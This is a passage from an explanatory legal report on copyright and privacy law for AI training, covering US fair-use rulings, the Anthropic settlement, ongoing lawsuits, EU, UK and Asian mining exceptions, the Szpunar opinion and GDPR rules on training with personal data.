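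Courts have known about this circular reasoning for decades. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York considered whether researchers at the oil company Texaco could photocopy articles from scientific journals. To avoid the circularity, the court counted lost fees as harm only if they came from markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy, so the court counted those lost fees. Later decisions from the same court added that an owner can't claim lost fees for a transformative use simply by offering to sell licences for it.

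Developers have since signed many licences for training data, so rights holders can argue that the market is real. Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit that counting the effect on this market was not circular. But a company may sign a licence because it fears a lawsuit, or because it wants clean files or early access to new articles, so the deals are weak evidence that the law requires a licence. They are good evidence, though, that licensing is practicable for some kinds of work.

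Judge Bibas sided with the copyright owner. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, a law professor's critique of the ruling, quotes him as holding that an effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough". He also put the burden of proof on Ross, which lost partly because it had not shown that there was no potential market for training data, according to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Thomson Reuters had refused to license the headnotes to Ross, which makes the case an odd example of a lost sale. The law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content* reports that Thomson Reuters used this refusal to argue bad faith, because Ross then obtained the material through LegalEase. If Mills has quoted the appeal ruling correctly, the Third Circuit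 also accepted the licensing argument.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument that unlicensed training harms authors by depriving them of licensing fees. Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market in licences for this kind of training, and Chhabria dismissed the argument as circular. In a separate case about song lyrics, Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025 to block Anthropic's training while the case continued. She would not accept that a licensing market had been harmed while it was still undecided whether training required a licence.

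The Copyright Office took the view that unlicensed training should count as harming the market where licences are available or likely to be. If the obstacles to licensing some kinds of work prove insurmountable, there is no working market to harm. A drawback is that the creators who are easiest to find and pay get the strongest protection. A large picture agency, for example, would be better protected than the owner of an abandoned blog.

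These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Under the older New York approach, a lost licence fee counts only when the use is not transformative. Bibas and the Third Circuit found Ross's use transformative little or not at all, while Alsup and Chhabria found the training of Claude and Llama highly transformative. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the purpose of the training, with lost licence fees as a supporting argument.

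Ross also pointed the Third Circuit to a statement by the US Department of Justice to support its case. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied that the statement supported a fair use defence.

### The Anthropic settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. In July 2025 he allowed the three writers to represent a class of copyright owners, which greatly increased the potential damages. Anthropic agreed to settle in August, and the parties announced the amount, $1.5 billion, in September.

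The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million files, because many files were duplicates. To qualify, a book also needed a standard identifying number and timely registration with the Copyright Office. Registration matters because American law generally requires it for statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving any loss. These damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

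$1.5 billion for 482,460 works is about $3,109 per work. The table compares this with what a court might have awarded for the same works.

| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic is therefore paying about four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. Authors will receive less than $3,109 per book, because lawyers' fees and costs come out of the fund and, for most trade books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default. That split leaves the author about $1,550 before fees and costs.

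Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval on 25 September 2025, and Mills dates the final approval to July 2026. The agreement requires Anthropic to pay in four instalments: $300 million shortly after preliminary approval, $300 million shortly after final approval, and $450 million plus interest on each of the first two anniversaries of preliminary approval, in September 2026 and September 2027. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files.

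In return, the owners give up claims about what Anthropic did with the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They keep any claims about Claude's outputs, and Anthropic gets no licence to train on their books in future. Owners of works not on the list give up no claims. Some authors left the settlement to sue for more. In December 2025 a group including the journalist John Carreyrou sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Perplexity over pirated books.

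The settlement paid $3,100 per book for piracy, though people often cite that figure as the going rate for training on a book. Some publishers have agreed to voluntary licences at comparable prices. Under Alsup's ruling, however, Anthropic could have bought a second-hand copy of the same book for a few dollars, scanned it and trained on it without paying the author. The settlement is therefore poor evidence of what permission to train is worth, but it gives developers a strong reason to avoid shadow libraries.

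### Cases still in progress

Mills notes that the cases that will test generative AI directly were still in progress in late October 2026. Most of the important ones are in California and New York. The Third Circuit's ruling does not bind courts there, so the appeals courts for those states could rule differently on training.

The largest group of cases is against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin sued in September 2023. *The New York Times* sued that December, alleging that OpenAI had trained on millions of the newspaper's articles and that OpenAI's models could repeat some of them word for word. A judicial panel has since brought these and similar cases together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In October 2025 Stein let the novelists pursue a claim about ChatGPT's output as well as its training, because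 he thought a jury could find its detailed summaries of Martin's novels too similar to the books.

Anthropic's settlement did not end the litigation against it. Music publishers sued it in 2023 over song lyrics, and in January 2026 they brought a second case alleging that it had pirated more than 20,000 songs. On 19 October 2026, Canadian news publishers also sued, alleging that Anthropic scraped their sites in breach of the terms of service and circumvented technical barriers against copying. US law separately prohibits breaking certain digital locks, so Anthropic might lose on the circumvention claim even if a court found its training to be fair use.

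Writers and illustrators have been suing Google in California since 2023 over the training of its models, and the publishers Hachette and Cengage asked to join them in January 2026. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued separately in September 2025 over the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Penske mainly complains that it has lost visits to its sites, so its case concerns retrieval and competition more than training.

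A group of artists sued Midjourney, an image generator, in January 2023, in one of the earliest AI training cases. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios' complaints include many images in which Midjourney drew recognisable versions of characters such as Darth Vader. Unlike the *Kadrey* authors, the studios can therefore argue, without relying on dilution, that Midjourney's output substitutes for their own.

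The music cases have moved furthest towards licensing. Universal, Sony and Warner sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the next month. Each settlement came with a deal to license music for new services. The settlements did not resolve Universal's claims against Suno or Sony's claims against both companies. Under the reasoning in *Ross*, Suno would have a harder defence than Anthropic had, because Suno sells the same kind of work it trains on.

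## What does copyright law require in the European Union, Britain, Japan and elsewhere?

In the United States, judges apply a general doctrine to AI training case by case. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Singapore have specific rules on copying works for computer analysis. Under the EU's rule, companies may generally train on works they can lawfully access unless the copyright owner has objected. Japan and Singapore let companies train even if the owner objects, with some limits. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research, and Australia has refused to create one for AI training. These laws mainly govern copying within their own borders, so a developer can often choose which one applies by choosing where to train.

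### The European mining exceptions

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market contains two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Member states had to write both exceptions into their national law.

Only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, museums and libraries, can rely on Article 3, which covers mining for scientific research. A research organisation must be non-profit, put all its profits back into research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Owners cannot opt out of Article 3, and contract terms that forbid this mining have no effect.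 The institution still needs lawful access to the work, so a university cannot mine a journal it does not subscribe to unless the articles are free to read.

Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The developer must have lawful access, which covers pages that anyone can open and material it has bought or subscribed to, and the owner must not have expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For online material, the reservation must be in a form that software can read, and Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* gives metadata and website terms as examples. Once an owner has made a valid reservation, Article 4 no longer applies to the work, and a company needs a licence to copy it for training.

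If a photographer in Lyon posts her pictures on her own website, a company in Berlin may copy them and train on them without telling or paying her. If she adds a valid reservation, the company must leave her pictures out of its next crawl or ask her permission, but a university may still copy them for research. The Directive does not specify what should happen to copies the company made before she objected.

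The EU adopted these rules more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and some lawyers doubt that they cover models that write and draw. The AI Act of 2024 weakens that argument. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. *CJEU receives first referral on chatbots and copyright* (2025), a post on the intellectual property law blog The IPKat, accepts that the AI Act established the link between mining and training. But it adds that training involves more than mining and that no exception covers "AI training" as such, so each act of copying must meet the conditions of an exception.

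National authorities have mostly worked within the same framework. Italy passed an AI law in September 2025 that permits mining with AI models under the existing exceptions. The consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) reads it as a clarification, not a new exception. In Hungary, the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as mining under Article 4, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*.

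### Advocate General Szpunar on training

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject is Like Company's lawsuit against Google over the Lake Balaton article. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court, concluded in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works.

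Szpunar also advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because they were hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company was not claiming copyright in them. The company relied instead on press publishers' right over "online use", and Szpunar did not consider training such a use. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the connection between the training question and the facts "spurious at best".

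Szpunar's view on training is therefore weaker authority than his view on chatbot answers. He describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges usually follow it. They could leave training out of their judgment, which AFP's *IA* (2026) reports should come within about six months.

He considers that training on works involves copying them, so a developer needs either permission or an exception. He concludes from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that it covers this copying, within limits. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) sets out two. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or get around technical protections. They must also respect reservations, which owners can make in robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages of a website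 crawlers may visit. On this reading, Anthropic could not have used Article 4 to justify building its pirated library in Europe.

Exceptions in EU law must also pass the three-step test from international copyright treaties. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Publishers can argue that training fails this test because they now sell training licences, so training without payment deprives them of a normal source of income.

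Schrepel (2026) reports in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar accepts that a market for these licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar still finds that training passes the test. He notes, much as Judge Alsup did in *Bartz*, that copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. He adds that licensing works one by one would involve considerable transaction costs.

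The evidence for this reasoning is weak. Schrepel, who studies competition law, counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion and found that 18 had no citation. Apart from one statistic that Google disputes, none of the 34 is supported by a measurement of traffic, prices or substitution. Such evidence ought to matter. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that the three-step test should take account of AI output that replaces the original works. Even *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post for the IPKat that defends applying the mining exception to training, accepts that unreasonable prejudice is a question for economic analysis. Good data on lost sales could therefore lead a court to a different answer, most plausibly for a song generator such as Suno.

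Google welcomed the opinion. Its spokesperson told AFP that Szpunar recognises that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. That is accurate, but it leaves out the copyright owner's power to object.

### Articles that a chatbot retrieves

Szpunar urged the Court to focus on Gemini's answers. He regards Gemini's retrieval of news articles as an online use, so the press publishers' right applies. That right protects how an article is written but not the facts it reports, because the EU did not want to give publishers a monopoly on news.

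In the Advocate General's view, a chatbot can infringe the publisher's right by obtaining the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It can also infringe by reusing the article's form of expression so recognisably in its answer that the reader no longer needs the original. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that the chatbot's provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps against them.

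The example Like Company gave probably fails this test. When a user asked for a summary of the dolphin article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long on the Tihany peninsula and reported critics' worries about the environment, neither of which the article mentioned. Rijo notes that Szpunar does not exempt chatbots merely because they paraphrase, but an answer built largely on invented details is a poor substitute for the article.

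Google argued that publishers who leave articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use. Szpunar rejected the argument partly because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may lose its place in search results. But later in the opinion he writes that his approach leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", since chatbots depend on their articles. Schrepel objects that these points conflict. A publisher who blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another newspaper's article. The objection seems right about Google, but less so about chatbot companies without a dominant search engine.

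Some scholars worry more about a ruling that goes too far the other way. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* argues that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy dominated by foreign multinationals, in which creators might still have no say over the use of their work and no fair share of the money.

### Two German cases

German courts have already applied the mining exceptions to AI companies and datasets, with different results.

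GEMA, which licenses songs for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos". ChatGPT had produced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI replied that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store particular texts, and that users were responsible for the answers they prompted.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI and granted an injunction and damages. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* explains that the court treated both the copying of lyrics into OpenAI's training set and their memorisation in the model as reproduction. The court held that the German version of Article 4 did not protect OpenAI, because permanently retaining lyrics in a model goes beyond analysing them. The decision was open to appeal.

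The same article criticises the court for drawing broad conclusions about AI training from a few selected outputs. This is a fair objection to the court's general remarks but a less persuasive one to the result, since OpenAI's model could reproduce the songs. The ruling is also easier to reconcile with Szpunar's opinion than it looks, because the law can permit a developer to copy a song for analysis and still forbid the developer to sell a model that retains the lyrics.

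The other case concerns LAION, the German non-profit that built LAION-5B. LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website so that its software could check whether the caption matched the image. It then published the link and the caption in its dataset, but not the picture. The agency's terms forbade automated downloading.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the German version of Article 3. It held that building the dataset was scientific research because LAION gave the dataset away free, even though companies also used it. The Hamburg appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 and held that the general mining exception applied too. It found that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could have understood a reservation written in ordinary English.

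The Hamburg rulings cover only LAION's assembly of a dataset, because Kneschke did not sue over the training of a model. They leave a gap in copyright owners' protection. A non-profit can compile a dataset under Article 3, which does not let owners opt out, and publish it for companies to use. A company that downloads the pictures to train a commercial model makes new copies, which need their own justification under Article 4, but the photographer may never find out about the copies.

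### Training done abroad

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that takes place there. If a developer copies a French novel onto a server in Virginia, the legality of that copy depends on American law. Many of the models Europeans use come from American or Chinese companies that may have done no training in Europe.

At a hearing in *Like Company* in March 2026, the judges and lawyers discussed whether EU copyright law reaches training done abroad. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, reports that Szpunar compared the situation to copying a book in one country and distributing it in another, and calls this line of questioning "particularly problematic". (Google funded a study of the case by Bonadio and Guadamuz, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026).) A shop that sells pirated books in Paris infringes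 French copyright wherever they were printed. The comparison works for AI only if the model contains a copy of the work, as a book does. It may hold for nine memorised songs, but it is much less convincing for the millions of works from which the model has kept no recognisable passage. Szpunar classed the question of foreign training as hypothetical, so the Court may leave it open.

The EU's AI Act tries to reach training done abroad by regulating the sale of models in the EU. A developer that offers a general-purpose model there must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) distinguishes the Act's duties from copyright law itself. The European Commission enforces the Act, which does not give a novelist a copyright claim over copies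 made in Virginia.

A second lawsuit by GEMA, against Suno, shows how much can depend on location. Conventus Law reports that neither side disputed that Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, which it took from YouTube by circumventing a download restriction. If Suno had made those copies in Germany, it would have failed the lawful-access condition as Szpunar reads it.

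### Britain

Britain left the EU without adopting the 2019 Directive. Its own mining exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, dates from 2014. It allows someone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis if the only purpose is non-commercial research. The researcher must normally acknowledge the source and may not pass the copy on without permission. As under Article 3 of the EU Directive, contracts cannot take this right away.

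A company that copies British novels onto a server in London to train a commercial model needs a licence unless an exception covers the copying. The British government proposed in 2024 to allow commercial text and data mining unless rights holders opted out, but it later backed away from the plan.

The leading British case shows that the rule achieves little against a company that trains elsewhere. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, for copying millions of Getty's photographs. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about the images users had generated, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

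Getty's remaining copyright argument was about imports. British law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" of a work. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty won only on narrow trade mark grounds, because early versions of the model had sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

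*AI in EU Law* (Hacker, 2026) describes the Getty and GEMA rulings as divergent. Much of the difference comes from the evidence, though the rulings also conflict in tone. GEMA showed the Munich court lyrics that the model could repeat, while Getty did not base its case on memorised photographs. A British claimant with good evidence of memorisation might do better than Getty, although researchers have extracted near-copies of only a small share of the training images from image models like the one in Getty's case.

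### Japan, Singapore and Australia

Japan has one of the most permissive laws. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work in any way necessary if their purpose is not to enjoy, or let others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The reasoning is that copyright protects the market for reading novels and looking at pictures, and processing them by machine for other purposes does not harm that market. The Article lists data analysis as an example and applies to companies as well as researchers. Copyright owners cannot withdraw the permission simply by objecting.

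The permission in Article 30-4 has two limits, which Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in 2024 in guidance that does not bind judges. The Article does not cover copying for a purpose of enjoyment, which includes training a model partly so that it will reproduce the creative expression in its training material. Fine-tuning a model on one illustrator's drawings so that it produces recognisable parts of them would be an example, but imitating only her style would not. The Article also excludes copying that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. For example, a developer may not copy a database sold for use in data analysis without paying for it.

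Singapore passed a more detailed rule in 2021. Section 244 of its Copyright Act allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a computer program. Commercial developers may rely on it, and contracts cannot exclude it. The developer must have lawful access to the material, so it may not get around a paywall, and it generally may not use copies it knows are pirated. It may share its copies only to let others verify the results or for joint research. Copyright owners in Singapore can therefore keep developers out by restricting access, but unlike owners in the EU, they cannot forbid training on a page they leave open to the public.

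Australia, by contrast, has rejected a copyright exception for text and data mining. Its existing exceptions cover purposes such as private study, criticism, news reporting and parody, and commercial AI training fits none of them well. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the possibility of a mining exception. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out that October and asked an expert group to examine paid licensing instead. Australian creators therefore have a strong right to refuse training in Australia, but like Getty, they may find that the developer copied their work in another country.

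None of these jurisdictions requires developers to pay for training that its copyright exceptions allow, although a government committee in India has proposed a law that would permit training but require developers to pay for it. The table shows the rules for copying within each jurisdiction.

| Jurisdiction | Is commercial training allowed without a licence? | Can the owner refuse? | Is payment due? |
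|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only if it is fair use | Not if the use is fair | Not if the use is fair |
| European Union | Generally yes, with lawful access, though the Court of Justice has not ruled | Yes, by reserving the right, except against research under Article 3 | Only under a licence, if the owner has reserved the right |
| Britain | Generally no; the mining exception covers only non-commercial research | Yes, except against that research | Yes, on the terms of the licence |
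| Japan | Yes, unless the purpose includes enjoyment or the copying causes unreasonable harm | No, if the exception applies | No, if the exception applies |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | Only by restricting access | No, beyond any charge for access |
| Australia | Generally no | Yes | Yes, on the terms of the licence |

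## Does privacy law require consent to train on personal data?

Privacy law seldom requires consent for AI training. In the European Union, a developer needs a legal ground to use personal data, but consent is only one of six. Most developers rely on legitimate interests, which lets them use the data if their reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws mostly exempt information that people have made public. Both places have stricter rules for some kinds of data, such as medical details in Europe and face scans in Illinois.

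### Consent and the other legal grounds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting and storing it. It can also apply to companies abroad that offer services to people in Europe. Moving work abroad therefore may not avoid the GDPR, even though a developer can avoid French copyright law by copying novels in Virginia.

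A company may use personal data if the person consents, or if it needs the data to perform a contract with that person, obey a law, protect someone's life, carry out a public task or pursue a legitimate interest. Training a chatbot is rarely necessary to obey a law, protect a life or carry out a public task. It is rarely necessary to perform a contract either, because a company can usually provide the service a customer asked for without training on their data.

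Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. A social network could ask its users for consent, but a developer that has copied billions of web pages mostly doesn't know whom to ask, and would have to collect more personal data to find out. Britain kept the GDPR's legal grounds after leaving the EU, and its regulator concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interests was the only ground available for training on scraped data.

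The main European guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that the GDPR does not rank the legal grounds, so a developer doesn't have to try consent first. To rely on legitimate interests instead, the developer must pass a three-step test.

### Interest, necessity and balance

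The developer must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example, so most chatbot companies should meet this requirement. But in a footnote on lawfulness, the EDPB also mentions processing that infringes intellectual property rights. A company that ignores a novelist's valid reservation against text and data mining may therefore weaken its position under privacy law too.

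The developer must also need the personal data. Regulators ask whether the data would serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would work as well. A developer does not meet this requirement if a model trained without personal data could serve the same purpose. A chatbot that answers questions about current politicians can hardly work without their names, but it has little need for the phone numbers of unrelated people.

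Finally, the interests and rights of the people whose data is used must not outweigh the developer's interest. Regulators consider how sensitive the information is, how much of it the developer collects, whether it concerns children and what harm could follow. They also consider what people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether the information was public, whether they had any dealings with the developer and whether they knew the information was online. Mentioning the training in a privacy policy does not by itself show that people could reasonably expect it.

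A novelist who posts a chapter of her memoir online might expect software to read it, but her sister, whose illness the chapter describes, might not know the chapter exists. The balance of interests could therefore favour the developer over the novelist but not over her sister, even though the developer makes a single assessment covering millions of people.

Extra safeguards can help a developer pass the GDPR's legitimate-interests balancing test. The EDPB suggests replacing names with fake ones, leaving out websites that object to scraping, and waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to respond. A developer could also offer an unconditional opt-out, which goes further than the GDPR's right to object. Under that right, people must give reasons connected with their particular situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

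The test is a real constraint, but its outcome is hard to predict. The EDPB lists many relevant factors without saying how much weight each should get. Developers make the first assessment themselves, and a regulator may not review it until training has finished.

### Meta's use of public posts

In June 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. Meta postponed the plan after the Irish regulator, which supervises it in Europe, also raised concerns. In April 2025 Meta announced a new start date of 27 May. The training would cover adults' public posts, comments and photographs, including old ones, as well as users' conversations with Meta's AI. Users could object through a form.

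noyb sent Meta a formal demand to stop. It pointed out that in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, and argued that AI training should not be easier to justify. It also objected that Meta could not recall people's data once it had published a model's weights for anyone to download.

noyb's best argument concerned necessity. Meta already has a way to contact every user, so it could ask them. noyb estimated that if only 10 per cent of some 400 million European users agreed, Meta would have enough text to learn the region's languages. The real share might be lower: in a survey of 1,000 German users that noyb itself commissioned, 7 per cent wanted Meta to train on their data. That would still be about 28 million people if the rest of Europe felt the same way. It is probably enough for German, though less obviously so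 for Estonian.

A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training its AI on posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in an assistant that understood regional habits, and it saw no reliable alternative. It thought neither synthetic data nor users' chats with the AI would work as well, and that Meta could not be expected to justify every item in so large a dataset.

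When it weighed the interests, the court noted that anyone could already read these posts and find them through search engines. Meta had also promised to remove some identifying details. The court thought users should have expected Meta to train on posts made after 26 June 2024, the start date in its original announcement. It found no such expectation for older posts, but allowed Meta to use them because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

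That reasoning is sound for users who read the notice, but much weaker for people who appear in someone else's post. The court acknowledged that only the account holder could remove or withhold such information, and that nobody could object for the accounts of schools and clubs. It allowed the training anyway because it considered the likely harm small. If the sister's illness had appeared on the novelist's public Facebook page, the sister would have had to rely on the novelist to object.

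The ruling is also provisional. The court had less than two weeks to decide and needed only to find Meta's version of the facts more likely than not. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judgment was final in the urgent proceedings, but the parties could still bring a full case. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. The Irish regulator let the training go ahead but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

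### Health, beliefs and other sensitive data

The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, among other things. A legitimate interest does not exempt a company from this ban. The company needs a specific exception, for example because the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public.

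The Court of Justice interprets the ban broadly. It covers information from which someone could infer an illness, even if the company had no interest in the illness. If a company collects a dataset as a whole and can't separate the sensitive items, one such item brings the whole dataset under the ban. On a literal reading, almost any company that trains on a large part of the web violates the ban.

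The Cologne court avoided that result. It held that people who post about their own health on a public account have made the information public. For information about other people, it drew on a 2019 ruling that the ban applies to search engines only once the person concerned asks them to remove a result. It reasoned that EU lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and could not have meant to make large-scale training impossible.

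This is the least secure part of the Cologne judgment. A search engine can remove a link within days, but a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model, as the court recognised. The sister also couldn't complain unless she knew that a developer had copied the page. The court said that in a full trial it would have to consider referring this question to the Court of Justice.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

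If a model's weights contain personal data, every company that stores or runs the model also needs a legal basis for doing so, and people may be able to demand that the company correct or erase their data in the model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, because their weights hold only statistical relationships between fragments of words. On this view, the GDPR applies to the training set and the chatbot's answers but not to the weights.

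The EDPB disagreed five months later. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from its weights or obtain it by querying the model. Regulators must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use to get this data, so a model that many people can download needs tougher testing than one that only a few employees can access. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never be considered anonymous.

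The EDPB's approach fits the evidence better. Researchers showed in 2020 that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce a real person's name, email address and phone number from its training set. Encoding the details as numbers did not protect that person's privacy. But the EDPB's standard is demanding, and a general-purpose chatbot that can give living politicians' birth dates can hardly meet it. California takes a similar approach to the EDPB, and its privacy law has stated since January 2025 that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

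Whether a model contains personal data also affects what happens after unlawful training. If it does, regulators decide case by case whether the developer may keep using it. Another company that wants to use the model should first check how it was developed, for example where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a truly anonymous model, so the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The developer could still be fined for the training.

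### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. One of them, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would have stated expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data left over in training sets, and a narrower definition of personal data.

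The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position on Article 88c. A compromise text dropped it in April 2026, as *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* (Agence Europe, 2026) reported. This was stricter than the EU's data protection authorities had asked for, since they had supported the article on condition that lawmakers added safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). By early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the article looked likely to return. On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position that included the article, renumbered 88bis.

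Under the Council's text, companies could process personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the balancing test would remain, and people would have a right to object whatever legal ground the company relied on. Companies could not deliberately collect sensitive data. If a company found sensitive data that had been included incidentally, it would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

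White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the current definition of personal data. But it added a rule on pseudonymised data, meaning data with names and other direct identifiers replaced by codes or other substitutes. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. The rule resembles a September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice. The rule could help a developer that buys coded medical records from a hospital, but not one that scrapes ordinary web pages with names on them.

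noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, and that the safeguards add nothing because the GDPR already contains them. noyb is right that most of the safeguards are old. It overstates the rest, because the text as Cornelißen describes it still requires companies to pass the balancing test. A more measured objection comes from the digital rights group EDRi. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. That seems a real risk, since regulators and judges may be reluctant to find that a use fails a test when the law names it as an example of what can pass.

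None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and will then have to negotiate a common text with the Council. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs have proposed to the privacy parts of the package. Until the two institutions agree, developers must rely on the existing GDPR and on how regulators and courts interpret it.

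### The United States

American privacy law covers particular kinds of data and particular industries. Federal law restricts what hospitals do with patients' records and what schools do with pupils' records, for example, but no federal law requires companies in general to have a legal ground before they use someone's data.

About 20 states have passed broader privacy laws. California's law lets residents ask companies to delete information they have provided and to stop selling it. These are mainly opt-out rights. The law also excludes "publicly available" information, including what a company reasonably believes people have made available to the general public, and most other state laws have a similar exclusion. A developer that copies an open blog will therefore often have no obligations to the blogger under privacy law, though the copying may infringe her copyright. In Europe, her posts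 would still be personal data.

The main exception is Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Campaigners used the Act to sue Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs to build a face-search service. The Act covers only some image training, because it doesn't restrict companies that copy photographs without scanning the faces in them.

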